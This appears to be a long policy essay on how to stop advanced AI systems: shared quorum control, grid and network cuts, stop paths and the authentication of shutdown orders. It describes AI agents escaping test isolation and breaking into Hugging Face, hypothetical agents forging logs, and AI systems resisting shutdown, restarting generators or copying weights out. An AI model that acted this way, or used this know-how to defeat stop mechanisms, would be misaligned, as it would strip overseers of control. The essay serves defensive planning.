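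The study group found that the safeguards were weaker than the number of votes suggested. After an inhibit order, the missiles stayed primed, and one more launch order from a different centre would have fired them. Some centres might not have known the missiles were still primed. The group wanted the equipment to reset itself after a short delay. An AI licensing system needs a similar reset, so that a signature from last week's failed renewal cannot count towards this week's quorum.

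A worse flaw was that the unstaffed silos contained the launch codes. One person who got into the equipment during maintenance could have learned the codes, produced the two valid launch orders that were supposed to come from separate centres, and fired the whole squadron. The group recommended that the equipment destroy its codes as soon as anyone opened it.

The group also doubted the usual practice of multiplying small probabilities. It warned that people in similar surroundings do not act independently, noting that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. It considered putting a guard with a separate switch beside every silo, but this was estimated to double the missiles' operating cost over five years. It settled for an additional switch, wired through a different network, in the same room as the launch officers.

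In October 2010, a squadron of 50 missiles in Wyoming lost contact with its five control centres for about 45 minutes, which raised doubts about the crews' power to cancel a launch. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the evidence pointed to a failed part, which had put routine status queries out of step and jammed the line. Blair, the former launch officer, argued in Time's *Could Terrorists Launch America's Nuclear Missiles?* that the real danger was that the crews could not have cancelled a launch. By his account, missiles that receive an illicit launch order wait about 30 minutes for a crew to cancel it. Security teams could not have reached all 50 silos in that time to lock the missiles by hand.

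Blair acknowledged that the Pentagon dismisses this scenario. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's statement that "one crew can't launch by themselves" also seems to contradict it, unless a timer for lone votes like the one in the 1961 design still exists. Even if the scenario is wrong, a veto that someone has to send can't stop anything when the line is down.

### When any one party can stop

The cryptographers' lost key suggests that it is risky if one party can halt everything by accident. Even when every party is online, honest and competent, there is a risk if several of them judge the same question and any one can act alone. Whether the action happens then depends on the party most inclined to take it, which is often the one that has made the largest mistake. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

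If each overseer can stop the model alone, adding overseers makes a mistaken stop more likely, even when all of them mean well. Suppose stopping the model would do one unit more harm than good, and each overseer's estimate of the net benefit has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each overseer then has a 16 percent chance of wrongly favouring a stop. If any one of them can act, the chance of a mistaken stop is 58 percent with five overseers and 82 percent with ten. If three of five must agree, it is 3 percent.

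By the same arithmetic, letting any one party stop the system works better when a stop is justified. If stopping would do one unit more good than harm, a quorum of three fails to stop in about 3 percent of cases, while the lone-party rule almost never fails. If justified and unjustified cases are equally common, the lone-party rule is better overall only when a missed stop is more than about 18 times as bad as an unjustified one. If unjustified cases are ten times as common, that threshold rises to about 180 times.

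Bostrom and colleagues recommend that a party in this position defer to the others more than its own judgement suggests. An evaluator who sees a danger the agency, the company and the cloud provider have all missed should ask what they know before acting. This advice is useful only if there is time to ask and the others have looked for the danger.

Keeping one-party stops short reduces the harm from the curse. The parties could agree that any one of them may shut down the running copies for 24 hours, and that extending the stop requires agreement from three of the five. The lone party gets time to persuade the others, and a mistaken stop lasts only a day. Each party should be able to do this only once per incident, so that one-party stops could halt the model for at most five days in total. Similarly, the Minuteman study group wanted an inhibit order to reset the missiles, but did not want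 one officer to be able to block a launch permanently.

The unilateralist's curse also applies to keeping a model running. If any one of five parties can renew the model's permission to run, the most optimistic party decides, and the other four cannot stop the model even if they are all worried. The same would be true if any one party could restart it.

### The case against a single holder

Some of these difficulties would disappear if one body held the whole authority. It could act quickly, without assembling a quorum, and everyone would know who was responsible. The main objection is the power this would give the body. If AI systems run hospitals, banks and armies, whoever can switch those systems off can threaten all of these institutions. The body could also halt its rivals' models while keeping its own running. An attacker or aspiring dictator would have to capture only one office to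 gain this power.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of a bad "lock-in", such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, in several possible futures. It rates the risk as high if the US government races to build advanced AI and controls AI development everywhere, and as medium if countries jointly build the means to halt it. These ratings are the judgement of researchers who favour the joint halt. They also rate the risk as medium if governments mostly leave AI companies alone, so even by their ratings, a shared off-switch does not make lock-in less likely than having no off-switch.

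In *d/acc*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues for decentralised technologies that help people defend themselves, and worries that superintelligent AI could permanently disempower humanity. He has also proposed an off-switch shared among countries. Bitcoinist reports that the chips in the largest AI machines would need weekly signatures from several international bodies. These bodies could withhold their signatures to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two while people dealt with an emergency.

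The signatures would not name particular chips, so nobody could practically authorise one machine without authorising the rest. This addresses the fear that a holder would exempt itself, because a country that blocked the renewal would lose its own industrial AI along with everyone else's. But for the same reason, the switch could not halt one dangerous model and leave a hospital's model running on the same kind of chip. And if the rule required a signature from every institution, any one of them could threaten to pause the world's AI industry, just as a single holder could.

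A quorum can also abuse its power. Three of five parties might halt a company's model to help a competitor, or refuse to halt it because they all profit from it. Sharing the authority makes abuse harder only to the extent that the holders have different interests and no single party appoints or pays most of them.

### Who should hold the shares

The company is the party least likely to refuse. If it always signs, stopping the model under a three-of-five rule takes three refusals from the other four holders. If the cloud provider also always signs, because it earns money while the model runs, all three remaining holders have to refuse. With the 80 percent chance used in the table, a justified stop would then fail 49 percent of the time instead of 5.8 percent. A four-of-five rule would still work fairly well, failing about 10 percent of the time. The number of consents required should therefore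 depend on how many holders would consider refusing.

There is little reason to give the company a share, because it can stop its own model without one. A cloud provider's share is easier to justify if the provider has not invested in the company. The provider can check that the servers have halted, but it usually knows little about what the model is doing.

The evaluator has better evidence and no customers to lose, but its share may be the easiest to steal, because a small research organisation is unlikely to withstand the attackers described in the SL5 draft. It may also depend on the company for access to the model. A refusal might end that access, and under a three-of-five rule it would achieve nothing unless two other parties also refused, so the evaluator would have good reason to wait for others to refuse first.

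The government agency can investigate, protect its share and answer to the public. It can also put legal pressure on the other parties. If the company, the cloud provider, the evaluator and the agency are all American, a US government willing to coerce the other three would control four of the five shares. Under a three-of-five or four-of-five rule, it could then keep the model running or stop it.

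To prevent this, each country must hold fewer than *k* shares, so that it cannot keep the model running alone, and fewer than *n − k* + 1, so that it cannot stop the model alone. Each country can therefore hold at most the smaller of *k* − 1 and *n − k* shares. Under a three-of-five rule the limit is two shares, so the holders must come from at least three countries. Under a four-of-five rule it is one share, so all five holders must come from different countries. Under a five-of-five rule no arrangement works, because every holder can stop the model alone.

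The reason to include a foreign state is that it is the only holder the home government cannot command. But it may also be a rival that wants the model to stop, or a thief that wants a copy. If the shares unlocked the weights, a foreign state that stole the encrypted file would already have one of the shares it needed. The parties should therefore use separate keys for decryption and renewals, and give the foreign state a share of only the renewal key. The foreign state would still want evidence before signing a renewal, and the company would hesitate to supply that evidence. Few companies or governments are likely to accept a foreign holder for a single commercial model. Without one, dividing the authority can protect against thieves and the company's self-interest, but it offers little protection against the company's own government.

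A shared weakness can also expose several shares at once. Suppose a thief has a 1 percent chance each year of stealing any given share. If the thefts are independent, the chance of losing at least three of five shares in a year is about one in 100,000. Now suppose all five parties use the same signing software, which has a one in 1,000 chance each year of a flaw that exposes every share. The shared flaw is then about 100 times as likely to defeat the scheme as separate thefts. Like voting channels, the parties should therefore have as little in common as possible. They should also rely on different evidence, because five signatures based on one report from the company reflect only one assessment of the facts.

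The parties also need a plan for a holder that nobody can reach. One proposal in the 1961 Minuteman study would have let a control centre check which other centres were still working. If none replied, the missiles would have accepted launch orders from that centre alone. Shrinking the quorum this way for an AI model would help an attacker, who could cut off the parties that had doubts and then run the model with the consent of the rest.

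Minuteman crews now have a safer arrangement. They must answer a prompt from the weapon system every six hours, according to The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger*. If neither they nor another crew answers within ten minutes, the missiles begin to listen for orders from an airborne command post, but they still launch only on a valid order. The authority passes to a named substitute, who must meet the same standard for using it. Each holder of a share could similarly appoint a deputy in another city, whose separate share the chips or the signing software would accept in place of the holder's. But each deputy would also be another person an attacker could bribe or impersonate.

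### Six places to stop an AI agent

A share in the decision to stop an AI system does not give a party the means to carry it out. Perez notes that an AI agent, a model connected to software that acts on other computers, can run on equipment owned by several firms. The study lists six places where someone could stop the agent.

| Where the stop acts | What can go wrong or continue | Who usually controls it |
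|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Other systems carry out instructions already issued | The model's provider |
| The agent's access to tools | The agent retries or finds another route | The firm that deploys the agent |
| The server that runs the agent's program | Someone starts the program again elsewhere | The deploying firm or its cloud operator |
| The servers that run the model | The program continues, with requests already sent | The model's provider |
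| The AI chips | Export controls cover buying chips, not running them | The chip maker or a regulator |
| The power supply | Effects elsewhere remain, and records may be damaged | The utility or the data centre |

The list of places to intervene is not complete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a test found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software components, and 700 of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez counts their message channel as a seventh place to intervene, one that nobody had planned for.

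Perez proposes that whoever controls each place should have a duty to keep a working means of stopping the agent there, and to use it when a competent authority orders a stop. Different parties can hold the authority and the equipment. In the example facility, the five parties could decide by quorum, and the cloud provider and the company would then carry out the signed decision.

Having several places where a system can be stopped helps when action at any one of them is enough, because an attacker then has to disable them all. It makes a complete stop harder when every one of them must act. If six controllers each carry out an order correctly 95 percent of the time, all six do so only 74 percent of the time. Perez sees no easy solution, because a single authority over all the places would have to stay in contact with each of them, put the steps in order and check the results. Splitting that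 authority among several agencies would make the coordination harder still.

Voluntary cooperation is a weak substitute for binding obligations. After the Conficker computer worm began to spread in 2008, security firms, internet providers and the managers of web addresses formed a group to contain it. A participant quoted by Perez said the group could not force anyone to act, because the members would have quit. Perez therefore wants each agent to have a shutdown plan before anyone deploys it, and wants that plan to bind every firm whose help the shutdown would require.

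Such a plan also gives an attacker more people to impersonate. Perez wants the equipment to check who sent each order and whether the sender is authorized to order that particular stop. The agent should have no part in the check and no way to disable it, or it could decide which orders to obey.

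## Stopping a facility from outside: power and network cuts

Most of the stop paths described so far depend on the company that runs the model, because its operators press the switch, its servers check the signatures, or its chips count down a licence. An *independent stop path* still works when the operator is unwilling to stop the system, cannot be reached, or has lost control of its equipment to an attacker. Electricity and network connections usually come from other firms, so people often suggest cutting them to stop a dangerous AI system. This is harder than it sounds, mainly because companies design data centres to keep running through such cuts.

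### Why engineers keep the stop separate

Feldgoise and colleagues cite the safety instrumented systems in refineries and chemical plants as an established kind of kill switch. Engineers keep these systems separate from the plant's ordinary controls because those controls may have failed, and nobody can rely on a broken controller to shut down the process.

Suppose the controls fail dangerously once in ten years and the shutdown system fails one time in a hundred when needed. If the two fail independently, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. If one control failure in ten also disables the shutdown system, perhaps because both run on the same computer, an accident happens about once in 92 years. Making the shutdown system more reliable in other ways would barely help, since these shared failures would cause about nine-tenths of the accidents.

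Who controls an AI facility's shutdown mechanism matters as much as whether the mechanism is separate from the model's software. An emergency power switch of the kind NIST's PE-10 control requires is separate, but it is in a room the company controls, and an unwilling operator can refuse entry. Requiring permission that expires comes closer to outside control, because the agency only has to stop signing renewals, but it still relies on chips in the company's possession. Separation also doesn't protect a shutdown mechanism from deliberate attack, since the Triton malware targeted a separate safety system.

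### Six rungs, from monitoring to the grid

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026), concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could quickly and legally stop an AI system by cutting its electricity. The paper ranks the possible responses in a table, with the least precise and most costly at the bottom.

| Rung | Response | Who acts | Why it may fail |
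|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | The developer or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | The developer or cloud provider | It has accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | The developer | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
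| 4 | Shut down the facility | The data-centre operator | The operator refuses, is out of reach or has lost control; a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges and the site's operator | Many private firms must act, one missed connection is enough to defeat them, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
| 6 | Disconnect the facility from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the system uses computers abroad |

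Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful in a mid-level emergency, with a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that someone can identify. If civilisation were threatened, officials might disregard the legal obstacles. The paper's example is an agent that a mid-sized firm has built from licensed weights and runs in a rented part of a data centre. The agent gains unauthorised access to several hundred organisations and extracts payments from them, while false logs prevent the firm's monitoring from raising an alarm. The original developer cannot stop the agent because the licence gave the developer no control over the finished agent or the servers.

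The responses above a grid cut can fail in four ways: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, an attacker has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against it, or people cannot agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI system could cause any of these by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people involved. Colgan and colleagues therefore argue that all four could happen together without extraordinary bad luck, because a hostile system would try to make that happen. This undermines any estimate that multiplies the failure rates of the six rungs as if they were independent.

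Their paper identifies five failure modes for a shutdown order, including the difficulty of finding the agent, on-site backup power, and legal and institutional uncertainties. Finding the agent is hard partly because running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the places that could run it are smaller, more numerous and harder to notice. US grid regulators are drafting a register of computing sites that would help find the largest ones. According to *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), it would cover sites of at least 50 megawatts with a high-voltage connection. If the example company runs 100 copies on ten chips each, and each chip needs about 2 kilowatts including its share of the cooling, the model draws only 2 megawatts, so anyone could run it in a building far below the threshold.

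Barnett and colleagues are more optimistic about finding the hardware than about controlling it remotely. They see no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers or inspecting data centres regularly, but they give the lowest readiness grade to chips that report their own location. Shipment records would at least give an agency a list of buildings to check.

Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules were not designed for urgently disconnecting an industrial customer. They also predate the idea that something happening inside a computing facility could endanger people thousands of miles away. The best-known federal emergency power over electricity lets the Energy Department order temporary connections of power plants and transmission lines, rather than disconnections (*The President and the Power Grid*). A court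 could eventually order a disconnection, but Heatmap notes that an AI agent might copy itself elsewhere in the meantime.

Perez studied past incidents in which someone could have stopped an AI system but nobody did. Legal authority was mostly what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms, while technical means were mostly missing for physical harms and AI agents. Two language models classified the incidents, so the division is approximate. It still suggests that a new law allowing officials to cut a facility's power would not be enough if backup generators kept it running.

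### What happens when the grid connection goes

During a power outage, data centres switch automatically to batteries for the first moments and then to generators. Even an operator who intended to obey a shutdown order would therefore have to switch off the backup supply.

Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has the world's densest cluster of data centres, has had several large transfers to backup power. The biggest happened on 22 July 2026, when part of a 230-kilovolt line came loose, apparently because of badly tightened bolts. The line's protection worked correctly, but nearby data centres disconnected from the grid in response to the disturbance. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, losing 2,970 megawatts of demand raised the voltage, which caused another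 1,099 megawatts of data centres to disconnect. PJM puts the total at about 3,800 megawatts, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. The owners returned the load to the grid within 30 minutes.

These sites' own equipment disconnected them; nobody cut them off. The episode therefore shows that backup systems can take over a very large load at once, but it is a poor test of how long they can last. In a longer event in July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load moved to backup power, none of it because of utility equipment, the American Public Power Association reports. Most of that load stayed off the grid for hours, according to Power Magazine. The data centres' controls typically counted three voltage disturbances within a minute, then kept the site on backup until someone reconnected it by hand.

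The closest parallel to an outside cut is a substation fire in the same area in the summer of 2025. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages* cites Virginia's environmental agency as saying that data centres served by the substation used backup power for several days. The evidence is one newsletter's account, but the duration is plausible because trucks can deliver more diesel.

Fuel also lasts longer if the site uses less power. Suppose the example facility normally draws 20 megawatts and stores enough diesel for 48 hours. If someone switched off everything except the servers running the model, which draw 2 megawatts, the same fuel would last about 20 days. A single copy of the model needs only about 20 kilowatts, which a large household generator can supply. An agency that cut the grid connection and waited for the fuel to run out would therefore stop the building's other work before it stopped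 the dangerous model.

### Resilience against accidents and resistance to orders

Companies buy generators to protect their customers from outages, and governments encourage them to. During a heatwave in July 2026, the US Energy Department told data centres on the East Coast to run on backup generators, which left more grid power for household air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls for further redundancy to protect data centres from grid failures and from physical and cyber attacks. Stopping a facility by cutting its power from outside depends on the same weakness that these policies try to remove.

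Some new sites use on-site generators for more than backup power. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes dozens of temporary gas turbines powering the expansion of one of the largest AI facilities. An electric utility cannot shut off a turbine on the customer's land, but a turbine fed by a pipeline depends on an outside supplier, so an agency might ask the gas company to close a valve. It is uncertain whether companies will build many off-grid sites. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that investors know little about how reliable such sites are, and that further problems could leave the AI boom more dependent on the grid than companies hope.

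A circuit breaker on the cables that feed the racks would be better than a switch at the grid connection, because it would cut power from the grid, the batteries and the generators all at once. Under the SL5 draft, these cables have to cross the shielded wall of the Red Zone anyway, so the company could put the breaker just outside it. An agency official could then cut the power without entering the room or coming near the weights. Batteries inside the racks might keep the chips running a little longer.

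Like most other stop paths, the breaker puts the model's availability at risk rather than its secrecy. It would be most exposed to hackers if the agency could open it over a network. If only an on-site inspector with a key can open it by hand, an attacker has to get past a person in a guarded building. But the inspector then needs protection from pressure by the company, and someone has to be there to open the breaker at night.

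### How much can leave before the power fails

A shutdown from outside is useful only if detecting the danger, deciding on a cut and carrying it out together take less time than copying the weights. Suppose a court order takes two days and the generators run for another two. The table below shows how much of the model could be copied out in those four days, for the original 2-terabyte file and for a half-terabyte version stored at lower precision.

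| Outbound speed | Original file | Smaller version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 2% leaves | 9% leaves |
| 10 megabits per second | 22% leaves | 86% leaves |
| 100 megabits per second | All of it, in 44 hours | All of it, in 11 hours |
| 10 gigabits per second | All of it, in 27 minutes | All of it, in 7 minutes |

With the tightest cap, the agency could wait even if the facility stretched its fuel to 20 days, because about 12 percent of the original file, or 48 percent of the smaller version, would have left by then. Without a cap, the whole model would have left before a judge had read the application. The cap therefore makes a slow power cut useful as well as hindering thieves. Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that can re-establish themselves on other computers faster than people can issue an order, because a power cut is unlikely to stop them.

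### Cutting the network first

Based on the table, cutting the network before the power seems better. A network cut doesn't trigger the generators, and it ends the copying and the model's access to outside systems. The copies inside the facility keep running, but they can do much less harm while officials decide on further steps.

An ordinary data centre is hard to cut off from the network because it is hard to find every connection. Several carriers may serve the building, tenants may have private lines, and a satellite terminal or mobile modem can replace a severed cable. Each firm also has to receive the order, believe it and act on it. An isolated facility built to the SL5 draft is much easier to cut off. It has a few monitored links, and a company trying to prevent theft already has a strong reason to know about every one, so securing the weights also helps the overseer cut off the facility.

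Cutting the network would fully shut down the AI if its chips needed an expiring permission to run, because the cut would also block renewals. The copies would stop when the permission expired, even if the backup generators still had diesel. This method depends on chips that nobody has built yet, but it would need no cooperation from the operator at the time of the shutdown and would leave the power on for cooling, lighting and record-keeping equipment.

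Once every link is cut, the agency can no longer read alerts from inside the facility or send an ordinary stop command, and the evaluator loses remote access to the evidence. The dedicated line for incoming stop orders should therefore stay open.

### From one chip to a whole building

A larger cut stops more besides the targeted AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues distinguish *intervention levels*, such as the network or the physical infrastructure, and note that each level allows narrow and broad actions. Someone could block one network address or disconnect many, and could disconnect one chip or an entire data centre. Each level has an *intervention owner*, the party with the technical control to carry out an order to intervene, which may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system.

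In the example facility, the range would look roughly like this:

| What the order cuts | Who can carry it out | What else it disrupts |
|---|---|---|
| One outside network address | The company or a carrier | Other users of that address |
| Every outside network link | The carriers, or the site's operator | All customers, remote monitoring and remote stop commands |
| One chip | The company or the cloud provider | The nine other chips running the same copy |
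| One rack | The site's operator | Any other work in that rack |
| All power to the racks | Whoever controls the breaker | Other models, unsaved work and some records |
| The grid connection alone | The utility | Possibly its neighbours, while the model runs on generators |

Disconnecting a facility from the grid is the least selective cut an outside party can make and, on its own, the least likely to stop the model.

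An agency has to know where the incident is coming from to choose the least disruptive cut. Feldgoise and colleagues also want it to know who owns the chosen mechanism, how to contact them and how to verify the result. The agency could answer those three questions in advance for known facilities, but it can't look for the source until the incident begins, and a narrow cut is impossible until the source is known.

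Broad cuts are becoming more disruptive. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue that AI is rapidly becoming integral to US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outrunning the ability to guard against the risks. The electricity grid is a particularly difficult case. If the power company in the example uses the model to balance supply and demand, disconnecting the facility removes a large load from the grid and, at the same time, a tool the company would use to adjust to the change.

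In the July 2026 event, demand across PJM's grid fell by almost 4 percent in about a minute, and the frequency, normally 60 hertz, rose to 60.092. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability. Cutting off a 20-megawatt facility would hardly be noticeable by comparison, since the drop that day was 190 times as large. But a sudden cut to several of the largest AI sites might push other data centres onto their generators, as the first wave of disconnections did in Virginia. With even ten minutes' warning, a grid operator could lower generation before the cut. The warning would have to be sent over a channel that the AI system cannot read.

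### When the model works against the stop

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, cites research demonstrating deception and shutdown resistance in AI systems as a reason to plan for incidents as well as try to prevent them. Researchers disagree about how likely a real system is to resist. Even Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, caution that not every capable system must seek power or oppose intervention. Planning for resistance is still sensible, because a shutdown method that works on a resisting system also works on a malfunctioning one.

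Because the AI system might try to defeat a stop, designers must identify everything the stop path relies on and check whether the system could reach it. This includes things not usually considered part of the AI system, such as generator controls, electronic door locks, the staff directory and call-forwarding software. If the generators take commands over the building's network and the model can reach that network, it could restart them after an operator has switched them off. A hand-operated breaker avoids this problem because it has no network connection.

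Some of the evidence for a stop should also be collected on equipment that belongs to someone else. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent writes the logs. Even a perfect switch would be useless there, since nobody would see a reason to press it. Carriers can count the data leaving the building, the utility can meter its electricity, and outside organisations can report attacks on their own systems. These records don't show what the model is thinking or planning, but they can reveal that a log is false. If the firm's logs show little activity overnight but the carrier's records show 10 gigabytes going to an unknown address, someone should investigate.

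Electricity meters can also partly confirm a shutdown. When all 100 copies stop, the facility's demand should fall by about 2 megawatts out of 20, which is easy to see. But a single copy still running uses only a thousandth of the total, too little to distinguish from changes in demand caused by the weather. Confirming that the last copy has stopped would require a separate meter on each rack.

The stop path also includes people, whom the AI system could influence. An official might ask the company's AI assistant to summarise the incident, or take a call from a convincing imitation of a colleague. The agency and the utility should keep printed contact lists and decide beforehand what evidence justifies a cut. They should also rehearse the cut, including by actually switching off a generator. A rehearsal would reveal problems that are hard to find otherwise, such as a key that doesn't open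 the breaker room.

Companies are moving towards faster, more automatic defences inside their own systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and that one AI system already monitors others. Automatic shutdown can act in seconds, whereas any outside cut takes hours. It can also deal with most incidents more precisely. But it does not cover the case in which the company's own systems are compromised. OpenAI owns the whole arrangement, and the monitor is itself an AI system that may share blind spots with the agents it watches.

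Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, Gruetzemacher calls for spending on resilience now, to reduce what an AI system could attack. A shutdown switch would not help in these cases, which include a model that has already spread to machines nobody can find.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

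The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face tested several of these ideas. The intruders were OpenAI's agents, which were taking part in an internal OpenAI test of cyber capabilities with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's security staff and AI agents detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Perez notes that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

The company under attack was therefore the first to know and the first to act. It had no authority over the agents, the weights or the servers, but it needed none to defend its own network. Blocking intruders at the victim's network boundary doesn't shut them down, and they may try somewhere else. However, unlike any rung of the Brown ladder, it works without anyone's permission and before anyone has found the culprit.

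During those four days, an outside overseer could not have ordered a useful power cut. Nobody outside OpenAI knew which building to disconnect, and OpenAI had not linked the attack to its test. OpenAI lacked the information it needed to act, rather than refusing to act, and neither a court order nor a power cut would have provided that information. A shared contact point where victims could ask the leading AI companies whether an attack matched anything they were running might have shortened the search considerably.

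The early account also understated the size of the problem, describing a single system that had strayed while pursuing its test objective. Reports published on 26 August, more than a month after the first disclosure, described roughly 1,200 agents that had exchanged over 70,000 messages. Someone who relied on the first account and ended one process would have left the others running. Uncertainty about the extent of an incident is therefore a reason to stop the whole test rather than only the agent that appears responsible.

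One incident cannot establish how well outside cuts work, particularly since nobody tried one. Hugging Face also relied partly on AI agents for its defence, so a broad order to halt AI systems, given before the source of the attack was known, might have stopped those agents as well as the attacker.

### Rival states with the power to sabotage

A foreign government can be the most independent way to stop a facility, because it needs no cooperation from the company, the utility or the courts, and the company's own government cannot order it to stand down. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, bases a security policy on this independence. In Barnett and colleagues' summary, states would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects to keep anyone from developing destabilising capabilities. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with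 the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

The threat of sabotage works only while the projects remain vulnerable. Generators, spare sites, guarded buildings and software that runs only when signed all make sabotage harder, whether the saboteur is a criminal or a government trying to prevent a catastrophe. A country that completely hardened its facilities would no longer be constrained by the threat, so its rivals might feel pressure to attack before the work was finished.

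The plan also calls for securing model weights, to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. In principle, a facility could meet both demands by guarding its weights closely while leaving its power lines and cooling plant exposed, but in practice the walls that keep spies from the servers also keep saboteurs out. The secrecy that protects a model also hides how dangerous it has become, so a rival has to guess when to act.

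One objection to relying on sabotage is that it works better against training than against a finished model. Wrecking a large training site could set a country back by months, but running 100 copies of a finished model takes only 2 megawatts, and a government that expects an attack will keep a copy of the weights somewhere else. Another objection is that an attack could damage the monitoring equipment and leave the model running, which would make a dangerous system harder to control.

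Mistaken attribution may be the most serious problem. In Virginia, badly tightened bolts caused data centres drawing 3,800 megawatts to switch to backup power in about a minute. During a confrontation between two states that had each threatened the other's AI facilities, that could easily have looked like the start of an attack. The Hugging Face case took four days to trace, even though the company that owned the agents was itself investigating. A government under threat might retaliate sooner. The sabotage could also come from the AI system, which might benefit from a conflict between the people trying to stop it.

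Supporters can reply that states already have the means and motive to sabotage each other, so a standoff exists whether or not they acknowledge it. An explicit threat might discourage a reckless project without being carried out. That is a fair point, but deterrence depends on each side being able to tell a reckless project from an ordinary one, and on the threatened government slowing down instead of hiding or dispersing the work. There is no experience with AI projects to show which a government would do.

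A foreign state that can cut a facility's cable does not count as an overseer, because that ability gives it no authority to order a shutdown. It answers to nobody in the country where the model runs, need not give reasons, and may want the model stopped because the model is useful rather than dangerous. The company's security staff regard such a state as a saboteur, even when its interests match everyone else's.

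A treaty could change this. If both governments agreed on the grounds for a shutdown, the evidence each would share and the sites each could inspect, a foreign inspector able to cut a facility's power would be an overseer like any other. The two countries could then harden their facilities against everyone else without weakening the check on each other. They would have to agree on the treaty before the hardening was complete, because a government whose facilities are already safe from sabotage has less reason to let a foreign inspector shut them down.

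## Who may order a shutdown, and how an order is verified

A treaty would change a foreign inspector's right to use a shutdown switch without changing the switch itself. Staff who receive an order to stop a model therefore need to know both who sent it and whether the sender has the right to give it.

### Authentic, lawful and justified orders

An order is *authentic* if it comes from the person or body named in it. It is *lawful* if that body has the power to give it, and *justified* if the evidence supports stopping the system. Three messages that might reach the example facility combine these properties differently:

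| Message | Authentic | Lawful | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged shutdown order in the agency's name | No | No | Usually not |
| An order from an agency official whose powers cover only safety incidents, sent to win a contract dispute | Yes | No | No |
| A demand from a hacked company that has traced the attack to the model | Yes | No, the sender has no authority | Yes |

Operators should disregard a forged shutdown order, but someone should still investigate the danger it alleges. The danger could be real, and the forger might be an employee who is afraid to raise an alarm openly.

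The official's order is the hardest to deal with because it passes every technical check. Operators on a night shift can't judge the limits of an agency's powers, and the company's lawyers may need days to do so.

A hacked company can't order an AI company to shut down the model responsible, but the AI company may stop its own model at any time. The hacked company therefore only has to reach someone with the authority to stop the model and persuade them. In July 2026, Hugging Face had evidence of an attack but didn't know whose agents were responsible, so it didn't know whom to contact.

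### What a signature can prove

A valid cryptographic signature on a shutdown order proves that somebody used the agency's secret key to sign that exact message, but not who used it. A thief with a stolen key or an official acting under threat would produce an equally valid signature. Like a licence, the order also needs a unique number so that nobody can reuse it.

Even so, checking a signature is far better than having staff judge orders by voice and writing style. Suppose that over ten years the agency sends one genuine order and impostors send 100 forged ones. If staff catch 99 percent of the forgeries, one still gets through, so half of the orders they obey are fake.

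A company can also attach limits to a key. It might register one agency key that can suspend a model for up to three days, and no outside key that can delete the weights. The equipment would then reject a deletion order from any outside sender, however senior. But it only enforces limits that people agreed on earlier, and can't check whether an order is lawful. It can't tell, for example, that a court suspended the agency's powers yesterday, or that the law allows an order only after a kind of incident that hasn't happened. It also can't judge the evidence behind an order, because the signature is equally valid whether the order is based on a true log or a false one.

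People therefore have to check the other two properties, and the best time to check depends on whether the action can be undone. For a suspension, the operators could verify the signature, stop the model, and leave the lawyers to examine the agency's powers while the model is off. Before deleting the weights, the company should establish all three properties. An order to *keep* a model running when the operators see a danger deserves more suspicion than an order to suspend it, because obeying it may cause irreversible harm.

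A stop order alone should never authorize moving the weights. Investigators often want a stopped model preserved, so a thief could forge a stop order that includes a request for a "forensic copy". The facility should treat any request for a copy as a separate operation that needs two approvals.

### The June 2026 directive

The US government tested its power over a commercial AI model in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Perez explains that Fable 5 was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but with classifiers that screened requests and diverted questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and was available only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government.

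Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control directive. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

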